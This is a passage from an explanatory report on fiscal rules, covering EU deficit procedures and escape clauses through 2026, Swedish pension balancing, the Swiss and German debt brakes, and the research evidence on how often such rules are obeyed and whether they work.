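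The European Central Bank said it was seriously concerned about the changes. The reformed procedure still had some effect on Germany, which missed its 2005 deadline and received a formal notice in March 2006. The Council closed the French procedure in January 2007 and the German one that June, after both deficits had fallen below 3%.

### Reverse voting and the zero fines of 2016

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU adopted six new laws in 2011. One of them added a fine of 0.2% of GDP for a euro country as soon as the Council found that the country had taken no effective action, without waiting for a notice. It also reversed the voting rule, so that the Commission's recommendation for the fine would take effect unless a qualified majority of euro countries, again excluding the one concerned, rejected it within ten days. A qualified majority generally means 55% of the voting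 countries, representing 65% of their combined population.

A reversed vote could have changed the outcome in 2003. The notices failed with 30 of 60 votes, but under a reversed rule with the same threshold, opponents would have needed 40 votes to block them. Ministers might have voted differently, though, if they had known that a vote for the Commission would count. Under the 2011 law, the Council still had to find by an ordinary vote that the country had taken no effective action before the reversed vote applied. In a separate treaty of 2012, the euro governments promised to support the Commission on the earlier steps too, unless a qualified majority of them disagreed.

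Spain and Portugal were the first real test. In 2015 Spain was supposed to cut its deficit to 4.2% of GDP but recorded 5.1%, and Portugal was supposed to get below 3% but recorded 4.4%. On 12 July 2016 the Council found without difficulty that neither had taken effective action, passing the stage at which the French and German cases had collapsed. The law then required the Commission to recommend a fine, which at the full rate would have been about €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal.

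The same law let the Commission recommend a lower fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. Both governments made such a request, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economic conditions and the reforms the two countries had already made. The Council agreed in August and set new deadlines of 2016 for Portugal and 2018 for Spain. The Commission also had to consider suspending part of their EU funding but dropped the idea in November.

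Reverse voting made it harder for ministers to block a fine the Commission recommended, but in this case the Commission chose not to recommend one. The 2011 reform had moved the decisive choice from ministers to commissioners, who faced much the same political pressures. Unlike the Council in 2003, however, the Commission acted within the rules, and both countries later met their new deadlines.

The EU has never fined a country for an excessive deficit (The Brussels Times, *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring*, 2026). It has come close three times. The Council fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018, both because a regional government had misreported its accounts. In March 2012 the Council voted to suspend €495 million of Hungary's EU funding because Hungary had failed to correct its deficit, but it lifted the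 suspension in June, before it had taken effect.

### The general escape clause, 2020 to 2023

The 2011 laws also contained a general escape clause. It let countries temporarily depart from their budget requirements in a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU, as long as this did not endanger the sustainability of their finances in the medium term. The Commission proposed using it on 20 March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the European economy, and finance ministers agreed three days later. The Commission kept it in use until the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices as reasons for the final year.

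The clause left the treaty limits and the procedure in force. The EU's combined deficit rose to nearly 7% of GDP in 2020, and almost every country exceeded 3%, but the Commission recommended no new procedures over pandemic deficits while the clause applied. The Council opened seven procedures in July 2024, including those for France and Italy.

This was a true escape clause, because lawmakers had written it nine years earlier and its condition clearly held in 2020. The extension to 2023 is more debatable, since most economies had returned to their pre-pandemic output by then. The Commission had no fixed test for when to end it.

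### A spending path for each country

The EU adopted its current rules in April 2024. Each country agrees with the Commission and the Council of the EU on a path for its net expenditure, which is government spending minus interest payments, some other items, and the revenue from new tax measures. The Council uses this path as the only operational indicator for its yearly checks. A country has four years to adjust its finances, or up to seven if it commits to reforms and investment. The rules also reduced the fine for ignoring a notice to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, on the theory that ministers would be more willing to impose a smaller fine.

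The path resembles the American spending caps of 1990 more than the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets. A recession alone no longer puts a country in breach of its path, though the country's deficit can still exceed 3%.

The rules kept the general escape clause and a national one, which applies to a single country facing exceptional circumstances outside its control. In March 2025, with Russia's war in Ukraine continuing, the Commission invited every member state to use the national clause for defence spending. The Council activates it for each country on the Commission's recommendation.

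| Date | Countries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 15 |
| October 2025 | Germany | 16 |
| February 2026 | Austria | 17 |
| June 2026 | Spain | 18 |
| November 2026 | Italy | 19 |

The Sofia Globe's *EU ministers activate flexibility in EU fiscal rules for Bulgaria* lists the first fifteen countries allowed to use the escape clause. Germany, which had already loosened its own constitutional debt brake for defence, also received the longer seven-year adjustment period, according to StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany’s defence spending plans*. Austria was under an excessive deficit procedure when the Council approved its request, according to Agence Europe's *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact* (2026).

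A country using the clause may exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. In 2026 the EU extended the clause to some energy measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels. Spending on these measures may use up to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total over 2026 to 2028, within the overall 1.5%, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, had asked for the general clause if the energy situation worsened, with coordinated national clauses as his second choice.

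The Council approved Italy's terms under the clause on 9 November 2026. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* reports that the allowance equals the rise in defence spending since 2024, as a share of GDP, plus the cost of eligible energy measures. Italy expects defence spending to rise by up to 0.9 points by the end of 2028. Even with the full 0.3% for energy, it would use about 1.2 of the 1.5 points available. It must report to the Commission twice a year. The Council will not enter the permitted excess in Italy's control account. This account is a running count of departures from the path and serves much the same purpose as the PAYGO scorecard.

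The extra spending still adds to Italy's debt. If Italy used the whole allowance, the Commission projects that its 2028 deficit would be 1.1 points of GDP higher than on the agreed path, and its debt 1.3 points higher. Italy has promised to make up the difference in its next plan, after the clause expires.

The defence clause is harder to classify than the pandemic one, because governments are following the procedure as written but reading its condition generously. The clause was already in the rules, and it has a ceiling and an end date, which the American label for war spending lacked. But it requires an exceptional event outside a government's control, and a planned four-year rise in military spending is partly a choice. The Commission also invited all 27 countries to apply before examining any one country's finances, and a year later it found a second use for the clause.

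### Ten open procedures in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Commission reviewed the ten countries under an excessive deficit procedure. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reports that the Commission held eight of the procedures in abeyance, those for Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The phrase "in abeyance" was also used in 2003, but it now refers to a pause that the regulation allows when a country is following the Council's recommendation.

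The escape clause can matter a great deal to that judgement, as it does for Belgium. The Commission expects Belgium's net expenditure to grow by 2.2% in 2026, under a ceiling of 2.5%. It expects growth of 3.1% in 2027, which is over the ceiling, but the excess fits within the clause's allowance of 0.7% of GDP for military spending. Belgium therefore complies, although the Commission forecasts that its deficit will reach 5.7% of GDP in 2028 without new measures.

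The Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action, the stage Spain and Portugal reached in 2016. If the Council agrees, the Commission could propose new deficit paths and the suspension of some EU funding, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so in principle it could also face a fine.

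The Commission opened no procedure for Germany, despite forecasting a deficit of 4.1% of GDP, or 3.3% after the defence allowance. According to Libero Quotidiano's *Ue, la Germania sfora sul deficit*, the Commission reasoned that the remaining excess was small, the forecast was uncertain, and German deficits often turn out lower than planned. An official added that countries find it harder to leave a procedure than to stay out of one, because they cannot use the defence allowance to get out. The Commission will review the case in the spring, when it has actual figures for 2026. Its reasons are defensible, but in 2003 a large country also received more time because improvement was expected.

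### Did flexibility keep the pact alive?

Defenders of flexibility can point first to the pandemic in 2020. Without an escape clause, the Commission would have had to start procedures against nearly every member state. Governments would either have cut spending while their economies were closed or ignored the rules together, which would have made the rules hard to enforce against anyone later. The clause let them borrow lawfully and left the limits in place, although it set no date for returning to them.

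The Council made a similar argument to the Court about 2003. It said that staying silent after the failed votes would have damaged the pact's credibility and left businesses and currency markets uncertain, whereas the conclusions at least recorded what France and Germany had promised. The four governments that opposed the compromise thought the conclusions themselves did more damage. They had kept their own deficits down, and ten countries due to join the EU the next year were cutting spending to qualify for the euro. Nick Eisinger of the rating agency Fitch said after the judgment that "there will always be a way out of fines", and so far governments have always found one.

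The EU's 3% deficit limit has lasted more than thirty years, while Congress abolished its fixed deficit targets after five. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the EU limit constrained governments, because Congress could abolish its targets with an ordinary law and the EU needs unanimity to change its limit. Governments that cannot easily repeal a limit have more reason to bend its enforcement, so the EU limit might have survived on paper even if everyone had ignored it.

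The deficits that followed each reprieve are better evidence. Germany, Portugal and Spain all got below 3% within about three years of being spared, as did France on the figures available at the time. The limit evidently still influenced them, although economic recoveries helped in every case. France's improvement did not last. The country was under a procedure again from 2009 to 2018 and has been under another since 2024. The Commission forecasts that, without new measures, France's deficit will be 5.7% of GDP in 2028, the same as Belgium's.

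## Which automatic fiscal rules have held when they cost money?

Sweden's automatic pension rule cut state pensions in 2010, 2011 and 2014, two of them election years, and is still in force. Switzerland's limit on federal spending has lasted since 2003, although Parliament greatly extended the deadline for repaying its pandemic borrowing. Germany's Constitutional Court enforced the debt limit against the government in 2023, but parliament loosened the limit sixteen months later. After protests in 2018, Spain dropped its formula for limiting pension increases.

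In Bosworth and Weaver (2011), in *Social Security on Auto-Pilot*, two American policy scholars compare automatic pension rules in Canada, Sweden, Germany and Italy. They describe four ways in which politicians weaken such rules without repealing them:

- Manipulation: they change the data so that the rule requires a smaller cut, or none.
- Evasion: they leave the rule alone and make up the loss by another route, such as a tax cut.
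- Suspension: they switch the rule off for a time, often until after an election.
- Erosion: they weaken it permanently, for instance by exempting a group of voters.

Bosworth and Weaver expected outright repeal to be rare. They also expected manipulation to be rare in countries with a professional civil service and open government. They expected evasion, suspension and erosion to be common, especially just before a cut or an election. Sweden's rule survived although its politicians evaded it and changed its formula.

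### How Swedish balancing lowers pensions

Sweden's current pension system dates from a reform of 1994 and 1998, which replaced a system from 1960 (Anderson 2021, *Politics and Organized Interests in Swedish Pension Policy*). Workers and employers pay in a fixed share of earnings, and most of that money goes straight to today's retirees. Buffer funds, which invest in shares and bonds, cover the gap when payments exceed contributions. Because the contribution rate cannot rise, pensions have to adjust instead.

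Pensions normally follow average earnings, less 1.6 percentage points a year, because the starting pension already includes that much growth. Each year the pensions agency calculates the balance ratio, which is the system's assets divided by what it owes to workers and retirees. If the ratio falls below 1, the agency multiplies the earnings index by it, and pensions rise more slowly or fall. This adjustment, called balancing, needs no vote.

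The figures for 2011 come from the accounts for 2009. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2014* values expected contributions at 6,362 billion kronor, the buffer funds at 811 billion and the pension liability at 7,512 billion. Average earnings had risen by about 1.9%.

- Balance ratio: (6,362 + 811) ÷ 7,512 = 0.9549
- Change in the index: 1.019 × 0.9549 ≈ 0.973
- Change in pensions: 0.973 ÷ 1.016 ≈ 0.958

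Pensions therefore fell by about 4%. The official figure, from unrounded numbers, is 4.3%. Without balancing they would have risen by about 0.3%.

If the ratio rises above 1 while balancing is under way, pensions grow faster than usual until they reach the level they would have had without the cut. Retirees can therefore expect their monthly payments to recover, though they do not get back the money they missed in the meantime.

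### What Swedish politicians changed in 2010

The first cut resulted from the financial crisis. The buffer funds lost 194 billion kronor in 2008, more than 21% of their value, and the balance ratio was expected to cut pensions by 3.3% in 2010, with an election due that September. Erik Åsbrink, a former Social Democratic finance minister, suggested putting 200 billion kronor of general revenue into the system. He doubted that the parties behind the reform could face 1.6 million pensioners while their rivals promised something better.

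Those five parties still had a working group on pensions, and the government referred the problem to it. The group rejected new money and agreed instead to value the buffer funds at their three-year average, which reduced the effect of the balance ratio in 2010 from 3.3% to about 1.7%. With slow wage growth and the usual 1.6-point deduction, pensions still fell by 3.0%, or roughly 7 billion kronor.

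Averaging was an override, because the parties loosened the formula when they saw the result coming. But it mostly postponed the loss. By the end of 2009 the funds had partly recovered, and the average was slightly lower than their actual value, so averaging made the 2011 cut a little deeper. The effect was larger in 2014, when the ratio was 0.9837 with averaging and 0.9900 without it, which added about 0.6 points to a cut of 2.7%.

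The government gave pensioners more relief by cutting their taxes. According to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report* for 2010, it did so because the pension cuts had become an issue in the election campaign. Bosworth and Weaver call the tax cut a clear evasion, since very few pensioners ended up with less money after tax. General taxpayers paid much of the cost.

Even so, balancing improved the pension system's accounts, as it was designed to. They moved from a deficit of 323 billion kronor at the end of 2009 to a surplus of 103 billion a year later, partly because the cut reduced what the system owed. If the government had topped up pensions from the buffer funds, the deficit would have remained and the next cut would have been larger, as happened with Medicare's formula for paying doctors.

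Bosworth and Weaver finished their study in 2011 and gave a mixed verdict on Sweden's rule. The rule has since held through another cut, in 2014, which was also an election year. That year, the Swedish Pensions Agency found for the first time that more people expressed confidence in the pension system than expressed low confidence.

Later changes made the rule gentler. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2018* includes a "damped" balance ratio, which applies only a third of the gap between the balance ratio and 1. A 3% shortfall therefore reduces pensions by about 1% in the first year instead of 3%, though a persistent shortfall leads to further reductions. By the end of 2018, balancing had ended and assets exceeded liabilities by 5%.

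### Pension formulas that governments dropped

In 1997 Helmut Kohl's government in Germany passed a "demographic factor" that would lower pensions as people lived longer. The opposition Social Democrats campaigned against it and abolished it after winning the 1998 election. They later found they needed something similar, and in 2004 they introduced a "sustainability factor", which ties pensions to the number of contributors per pensioner.

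A separate part of the formula, the Riester factor, also held pensions down. In May 2008, with an election the next year, a coalition of the two largest parties suspended it for 2008 and 2009. Pensions rose by 1.1% in 2008 instead of 0.46%. The suspension cost about €2.6 billion over the two years, and the government promised to apply the missing reductions in 2012 and 2013. The loss that pensioners avoided was very small compared with the Swedish cuts.

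Italy's 1995 pension reform required a review every ten years of the figures used to convert contributions into pensions. Politicians never adopted the first revision, due in 2005. In 2007 they moved to a review every three years, and by 2010 Italy had linked its retirement age to life expectancy. Bosworth and Weaver attribute this tightening to the country's continuing fiscal crisis rather than to the original rule.

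Spain abandoned its pension formula. A 2013 law tied yearly pension increases to the finances of the social security system, with a minimum rise of 0.25% and a maximum of inflation plus half a point. The system was in deficit, so pensioners received the minimum every year from 2014. At first this cost them little, because prices were flat or falling. Once inflation returned, pensions lost purchasing power, and in early 2018 pensioners held large protests in many cities.

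Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy had no majority and needed the votes of the Basque Nationalist Party to pass that year's budget. To win them, he agreed to raise pensions by 1.6% instead of 0.25%, among other concessions. The budget also postponed from 2019 to 2023 a second rule, which would have lowered new pensions as life expectancy rose. Rajoy lost office that June, and in 2021 a Socialist-led government restored the link to inflation by law and repealed the second rule before it took effect.

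Bosworth and Weaver thought a rule was most likely to be fully reversed when a party that had never supported it came to power. Spain fits this pattern, since Rajoy's People's Party passed the 2013 law without the main opposition's support. But Rajoy's own government was the first to override the rule, after four years in which it had cost people little.

### Switzerland's spending ceiling and its two accounts

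The Swiss debt brake covers the whole federal budget. Voters approved it in a December 2001 referendum, with 85% in favour according to Swissinfo, and it took effect in 2003. Tax receipts were falling at the time, and Parliament gave the government until 2007 to comply fully while it passed savings programmes.

Article 126 of the Swiss constitution requires the federal government to keep its receipts and spending in balance over time. According to the Swiss government's brochure on the rule, the spending ceiling in each budget depends on expected receipts, adjusted for the state of the economy. The ceiling is above receipts in a weak year, so the government may run a deficit, and below them in a boom, when it must run a surplus. A recession therefore does not force cuts, whereas it could under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings.

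According to *Debt Brake*, a report by the Law Library of Congress, Swiss officials also record any difference between actual spending and the ceiling in a compensation account. The government has to make up a debit in later years. Shifting a payment across the year-end gains little, because the money still counts in the next year. The American act of 1985 did not require the government to make up missed targets.

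The compensation account has rarely constrained budgets. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake* reports that the account had a credit of CHF 20.1 billion at the end of 2023, because past budgets had done better than the rule required. That year's deficit exceeded the permitted amount by CHF 0.4 billion, only the second such breach since 2005, and the administration charged the excess to the account.

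The Swiss parliament can raise the spending ceiling for extraordinary needs such as severe recessions, natural disasters and pandemics. Using this escape clause requires a majority of all members in each chamber, not just of those voting. Extraordinary spending goes into a separate amortisation account, and the government must repay any shortfall there too. The German and American emergency clauses have also let governments spend more in a crisis, but the American one did not require Congress to pay the money back.

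### Repaying the Swiss pandemic debt

According to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Federal debt*, the government made about CHF 35 billion available during the pandemic. The law gave it six years to clear the resulting shortfall. In 2021 and 2022 ministers argued for more time, and Parliament moved the deadline to 2035, with an option to extend it to 2039. Parliament still required the government to repay the whole amount.

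Parliament overrode the rule by extending the deadline. It could do this without asking voters to amend the constitution, because the constitution contains the principle but an ordinary law sets the deadline.

Swissinfo reported that the government also planned to avoid tax rises and a savings programme by using CHF 1.3 billion a year of extra profits from the Swiss National Bank, the central bank, and about CHF 1 billion a year from unspent budgets and surpluses. But the bank made a huge loss in 2022 and paid out nothing for that year or the next.

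The Swiss Federal Finance Administration's accounts for 2024 show how slow repayment has been. The ordinary budget had a surplus of CHF 817 million in a year when the state of the economy allowed a deficit of CHF 504 million, so the government did CHF 1,321 million better than the ceiling required. An extraordinary deficit of CHF 897 million offset most of that. The remaining CHF 424 million reduced the shortfall from CHF 27.2 billion to CHF 26.8 billion.

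A year later the debt was CHF 26.3 billion. To clear it by 2035, the government would have to repay about CHF 2.6 billion a year, five times the recent pace. Even the 2039 deadline would require CHF 1.9 billion a year. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration currently assumes a central bank payment of CHF 1 billion, of which only CHF 333 million counts as additional. That is about a quarter of the original sum.

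The government has treated the cost of housing refugees from Ukraine as extraordinary spending (CHF 470 million in the 2026 budget), but from 2027 all of it has to fit under the ceiling. Parliament will then have to spend less elsewhere or raise more revenue.

Critics of Switzerland's debt brake dispute how strict it should be, though the government calls its achievements "undisputed" in its brochure. The economist Marius Brülhart told Swissinfo that it is the strictest such rule in the world, and that the implementing law made it stricter still, so that it reduces debt as a share of the economy instead of just stopping its growth. Nils Soguel, a professor of public finance at Lausanne, credits it with much of Switzerland's success. The rule has clearly constrained ordinary budgets for twenty years, but its hardest test, repaying the pandemic debt, has been put off until the 2030s.

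### Germany's debt brake in court

Germany wrote a debt brake into its constitution, the Basic Law, in 2009. Since 2016, after a transition period, the federal government has been able to borrow no more than 0.35% of GDP a year, adjusted for the state of the economy (Uebelmesser, 2023, *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget*). A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit for a natural disaster or an emergency outside the government's control, if they also adopt a plan to repay the debt.

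The Bundestag suspended the debt brake for 2020, 2021 and 2022. It authorised €60 billion more pandemic borrowing for 2021 than the government needed. A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had promised to invest in climate projects and to respect the debt brake. In early 2022 it moved the unused permission to borrow into a climate fund, backdated to the 2021 budget, so that it could spend the money in later years when the limit would apply again.

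This resembled the American use of war funding to make room under the spending caps, but German opposition members could go to court, and the largest opposition group, the Christian Democrats, did. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) declared the transfer void. Parliament had to adopt a supplementary budget before the end of the year it covered, and it had passed this one the following year. *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, Waldhoff's commentary on the case, summarises the wider holding that the government may use emergency borrowing only for the emergency that justified it, and only within a strict time limit.

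The German court's ruling took away €60 billion at once. It did not depend on anyone's cooperation, because the government could not borrow without a valid law. In 2004, by contrast, the European Court of Justice annulled the decision to spare France and Germany, but only finance ministers could restart the procedure. ZEW's *The Traffic Light Coalition Is Facing a Budgetary Mess*, a comment by the economist Friedrich Heinemann, describes the coalition's position after the German ruling.

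The judgment also cast doubt on money the government had borrowed in 2021 and 2022 for energy subsidies and flood relief and paid out in 2023. Parliament responded by suspending the debt brake for 2023 as well, a few weeks before the year ended. This gave legal cover to about €45 billion already spent, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Bundestag adopts debt brake and supplementary budget*. The flood and the energy crisis were real emergencies, but the debt brake could not restrain spending if parliament suspended it after the money was paid out.

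### The German amendment of March 2025

The coalition collapsed in November 2024 in a dispute over the 2025 budget and whether to suspend the debt brake again. The Christian Democrats, who had gone to court over €60 billion of borrowing, won the election in February 2025 and then negotiated an amendment with the Social Democrats and Greens to allow far more.

The amendment exempted defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP from the limit. It also allowed a €500 billion special fund for infrastructure and climate projects, and let the federal states, which previously could not borrow, together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP. The Bundestag passed it on 18 March by 513 votes to 207, with 489 needed. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it three days later.

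The timing of the vote shows that the two-thirds requirement mattered. In the newly elected Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left Party would together hold just over a third of the seats, enough to block an amendment. The negotiating parties therefore recalled the outgoing parliament to vote before the new one met. They also needed the support of the Greens, who secured €100 billion of the new fund for climate purposes in return.

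The 0.35% limit still applies to the rest of the federal budget in 2026. Loosening it further would again need a two-thirds majority in both houses, and the governing parties hold only a little over half of the seats in the Bundestag. The debt brake still constrains this part of the budget, though the largest budget pressures now fall outside it.

### What the surviving rules have in common

| Rule | Legal rank | Who can override it | First large cost | Who bore it | How far softened |
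|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss debt brake | Constitution; repayment deadline in ordinary law | Voters and cantons for the principle; Parliament for the deadline | Pandemic shortfall, CHF 27.2bn at end-2023 | No identifiable group so far | Six-year deadline moved to 2035, possibly 2039 |
| Swedish pension balancing | Ordinary law | Simple majority; in practice, five parties acting together | Pensions cut by 3.0% in 2010 | Pensioners, then taxpayers through tax relief | Cuts spread over time and largely offset |
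| German debt brake | Constitution | Two thirds of both houses; a majority of Bundestag members in an emergency | €60bn of borrowing permission lost in 2023 | Climate and industrial projects | Defence largely exempt, €500bn fund outside the limit |
| German pension formula | Ordinary law | Simple majority | Rise of 0.46% due in 2008 | Future contributors; pensioners were spared | One factor suspended for two years |
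| Spanish pension formula | Ordinary law | Simple majority | Rise of 0.25% due in 2018 | Pensioners, until that year's budget | Repealed |

Legal rank does not explain the results on its own. Sweden's rule is an ordinary law that a simple majority could have cancelled, yet it cut pensions three times. Germany's debt brake is in the constitution, and parliament still exempted a large amount of borrowing from it. Constitutional status did prevent less visible ways around the rule. A German government could not relabel pandemic money for other uses, so it had to persuade an opposition party and vote openly in parliament.

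Agreement among the main parties fits the record better. Weaver (2011) argues in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* that automatic pension rules last when the parties that adopted them continue to act together. The Swedish parties had a standing group to settle the 2010 dispute, so none gained much by promising to scrap the rule. Spain's formula and Germany's demographic factor each came from one side of politics, and the other side could campaign against them.

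How the loss is spread over time may matter as much. Swedish pensioners lost a few per cent, and the rule allowed their pensions to return to their old level. Swiss ministers could spread repayment over many years. Spanish pensioners could expect only the minimum rise for as long as the system was in deficit, with inflation reducing the value of their pensions each year. In Sweden the tax cut also let politicians help voters without changing the rule, though it moved much of the loss to the Treasury. A rule that survives this way may save less public money overall than its own accounts show.

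Like the continuing American cut to mandatory programmes, the Swedish rule takes effect unless legislators pass a law to stop it. That cannot be enough by itself to make a rule hold, because the Spanish formula worked the same way and did not hold.

These few cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often such rules survive. *Any Social Security Legislative Package Should Include an Automatic Adjustment Mechanism*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, cites an OECD count of only seven countries with automatic mechanisms designed to keep pensions fully financed. Some of these mechanisms have never had to impose a loss. In Canada, if the pension plan faces a long-term shortfall and ministers cannot agree on a remedy, contributions rise and benefits freeze automatically. By 2011 this had never happened. The closest call came just before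 the first review under the new rules, when the government dismissed the chief actuary. He said officials had pressed him to change assumptions that pointed to a small contribution increase. The government denied this. His replacement reported a small surplus.

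## How often are fiscal rules obeyed, and do they work even when broken?

Between 2004 and 2024, countries with deficit rules exceeded their limit in 47% of cases, and countries with debt rules in 44%. Even so, EU deficits seem to have been smaller than they would have been without the 3% limit, including in countries that broke it. The evidence for that effect is weaker than the evidence on compliance, because governments that choose to adopt a rule may have budgeted differently from others anyway.

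### Many rules, fewer triggers

The *Fiscal Rules Dataset* of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers fiscal rules in 123 economies from 1985 to 2024. It counts only lasting numerical limits and leaves out spending ceilings that a government can change every year. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* that 122 economies had at least one such rule at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2000. The average country has almost three, most often limits on the deficit and the debt.

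Most of these countries have no trigger in the sense used so far. About 40% have a correction mechanism, a provision that states what the government must do after a breach, up from 4% in 2000. Some mechanisms require spending or tax changes of a set size, and others require only a report or a plan. The other countries have a limit but no stated consequence for exceeding it.

Lenders seem to care whether a fiscal rule specifies corrections in advance. Alonso and colleagues cite a comparison in which countries that adopted such rules saw their borrowing premium (the extra interest lenders demand from a riskier government) fall relative to similar countries, by about 0.3 percentage points after six months and 0.75 after a year. Acalin (2025), in *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, also recommends corrections with set timelines and measures. But a lower premium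 in the first year reflects lenders' expectations, and most of those governments had not yet had to make a painful correction.

Escape clauses are much more common than correction mechanisms. More than two thirds of fiscal rules now have one. Fewer than two were in use worldwide in an average year of the 2010s, but 52 were in use in 2020, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Many clauses did not require the government to publish a plan for returning to its limits.

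### How far over, and for how long

Compliance was already poor before the pandemic. From 2009 to 2019, around 20% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging economies exceeded their deficit limits, and about 60% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging economies exceeded their debt limits.

In 2020 more than 80% of countries with deficit rules exceeded their limits. Five years after the pandemic, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging and developing ones still do, typically by 2.0 to 2.5% of GDP. More than two thirds of countries with rules changed at least one of them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half of the countries in the sample loosened their targets. Alonso and colleagues found that many of these changes had not improved compliance.

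They also estimated how quickly a country returns to its own average after exceeding a limit. For deficits, about 58% of the gap remains a year later. A typical gap of 1.9% of GDP would therefore shrink to 1.1%, then 0.6%, then 0.4%, and to about 0.2% after four years. The gap closes much more slowly for debt. Each year 87% of it remains, so about a quarter would be left after ten years. A country that closes the gap has only returned to its own average, which may itself be above the limit.

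These figures compare budgets with limits, but a budget can lawfully exceed a limit if the government has invoked an escape clause or if the limit applies only from a future year. The compliance rate in the pandemic years is far higher if every suspended rule is counted as obeyed.

The opposite error, counting a government as compliant when it moved the limit before anyone checked, is harder to correct. According to official reports, the United States has complied with its 2010 PAYGO law every year, because Congress took the costs off the scorecard first.

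### How the EU's rules are scored

The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, avoids part of this problem by ignoring the law's exceptions. Its *Compliance Tracker* compares each member state's figures with the four main numerical rules of the Stability and Growth Pact for every year since 1998.

- Deficit: a country passes if its deficit is at most 3% of GDP, or if it exceeds 3% by no more than half a point for a single year.
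- Debt: a country passes if its debt is at most 60% of GDP or is falling fast enough.
- Structural balance, which is the budget balance adjusted for the state of the economy: a country passes if it meets a target or improves by a set amount each year.
- Expenditure: a country passes if its net expenditure grows no faster than a ceiling.

Escape clauses and paused procedures do not change the compliance score. Belgium's expected spending in 2027 would therefore count as a breach of the expenditure rule, even though it is lawful, but only because of the defence clause.

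Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, described an early version of the database and called the record mixed. Before the 2024 reform, member states complied in just over half of cases, averaged over countries, years and rules, with large and persistent differences between countries. That is close to the worldwide figure, even though the EU has had more enforcement machinery than almost anyone else.

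Starting in 2025, the secretariat had to change the tests to match the reformed pact, so a country's score can now improve without any change in its budget. Debt is the clearest example. Until 2024, a country with debt above 60% of GDP had to reduce the excess by a twentieth a year, on average over three years. Since then, it has had to cut its debt by 1 point of GDP a year if the debt is above 90%, and by half a point if it is between 60% and 90%.

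| Debt (% of GDP) | Yearly fall required until 2024 | Yearly fall required from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| 80% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| 120% | 3 points | 1 point |

A government that cuts its debt from 120% to 118.5% of GDP fails the old test but passes the new one. The old requirement may well have been unrealistic for countries with high debts. But if average compliance rises over the next few years, the easier test will account for some of the increase.

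### Thrifty governments adopt rules

A compliance rate can't show whether a rule changed anything. One country may obey a limit it would never have approached anyway, and another may exceed its limit slightly when it would have exceeded it by much more without the rule. To measure a rule's effect, we need to know what the government would have done without it.

The simplest way to test whether fiscal rules work is to compare countries that have them with countries that don't, but this can easily mislead. Suppose one country always runs deficits of about 1% of GDP, adopts a 3% limit, and carries on as before. Its neighbour runs deficits of 4% and adopts no rule. Anyone who compared the two would credit the rule with a three-point difference that it did not cause. Economists call this the selection problem. It can also hide a real effect, since some governments adopt rules because their deficits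 are out of control.

Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter's *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018) examines how much the selection problem matters. It is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier research, covering 30 studies from about a decade. Taken at face value, the studies show that rules restrain deficits, spending or debt, but those that ignore the selection problem are biased. Journals were also more likely than working-paper series to publish significant restraining effects, as a 2016 version of the paper had already reported, so the published record probably makes rules look more effective than the full set of results would. With both problems considered, the effect is no longer statistically significant by the usual standards.

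The studies can't reliably distinguish the effect from zero, though it may exist. Heinemann and colleagues estimated its size only from a small group of comparable studies, and described that estimate as suggestive.

Later work has not settled the question. Alonso and colleagues rated the strength of each country's rules by their legal status, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility. Advanced economies with stronger deficit rules tended to exceed their limits by less, but the link was not statistically significant in emerging and developing economies. This comparison also has the selection problem, since governments that intend to obey a rule have less reason to resist a strict one. López-Villavicencio (2024) used methods designed to address selection to study compliance in the EU, and concluded that strong rules are not necessary for better fiscal discipline.

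### Deficits near the 3% line

The best evidence that a rule can work while governments are breaking it comes from the EU's deficit limit. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, studied EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. Twenty-eight of the countries adopted the limit, starting with twelve in 1992, and seven, including Switzerland, Turkey and Iceland, never did.

The average deficit was 2.7% of GDP in years when a country had the limit and 3.0% in years when it didn't. This small gap may not reflect the limit's effect, because the two groups also differed in income, inflation, past deficits and much else. To account for these differences, Caselli and Wingender first estimated how likely each country was to adopt the limit in a given year, using those characteristics along with debt, the age of the population, political stability and trade with the EU's core members.

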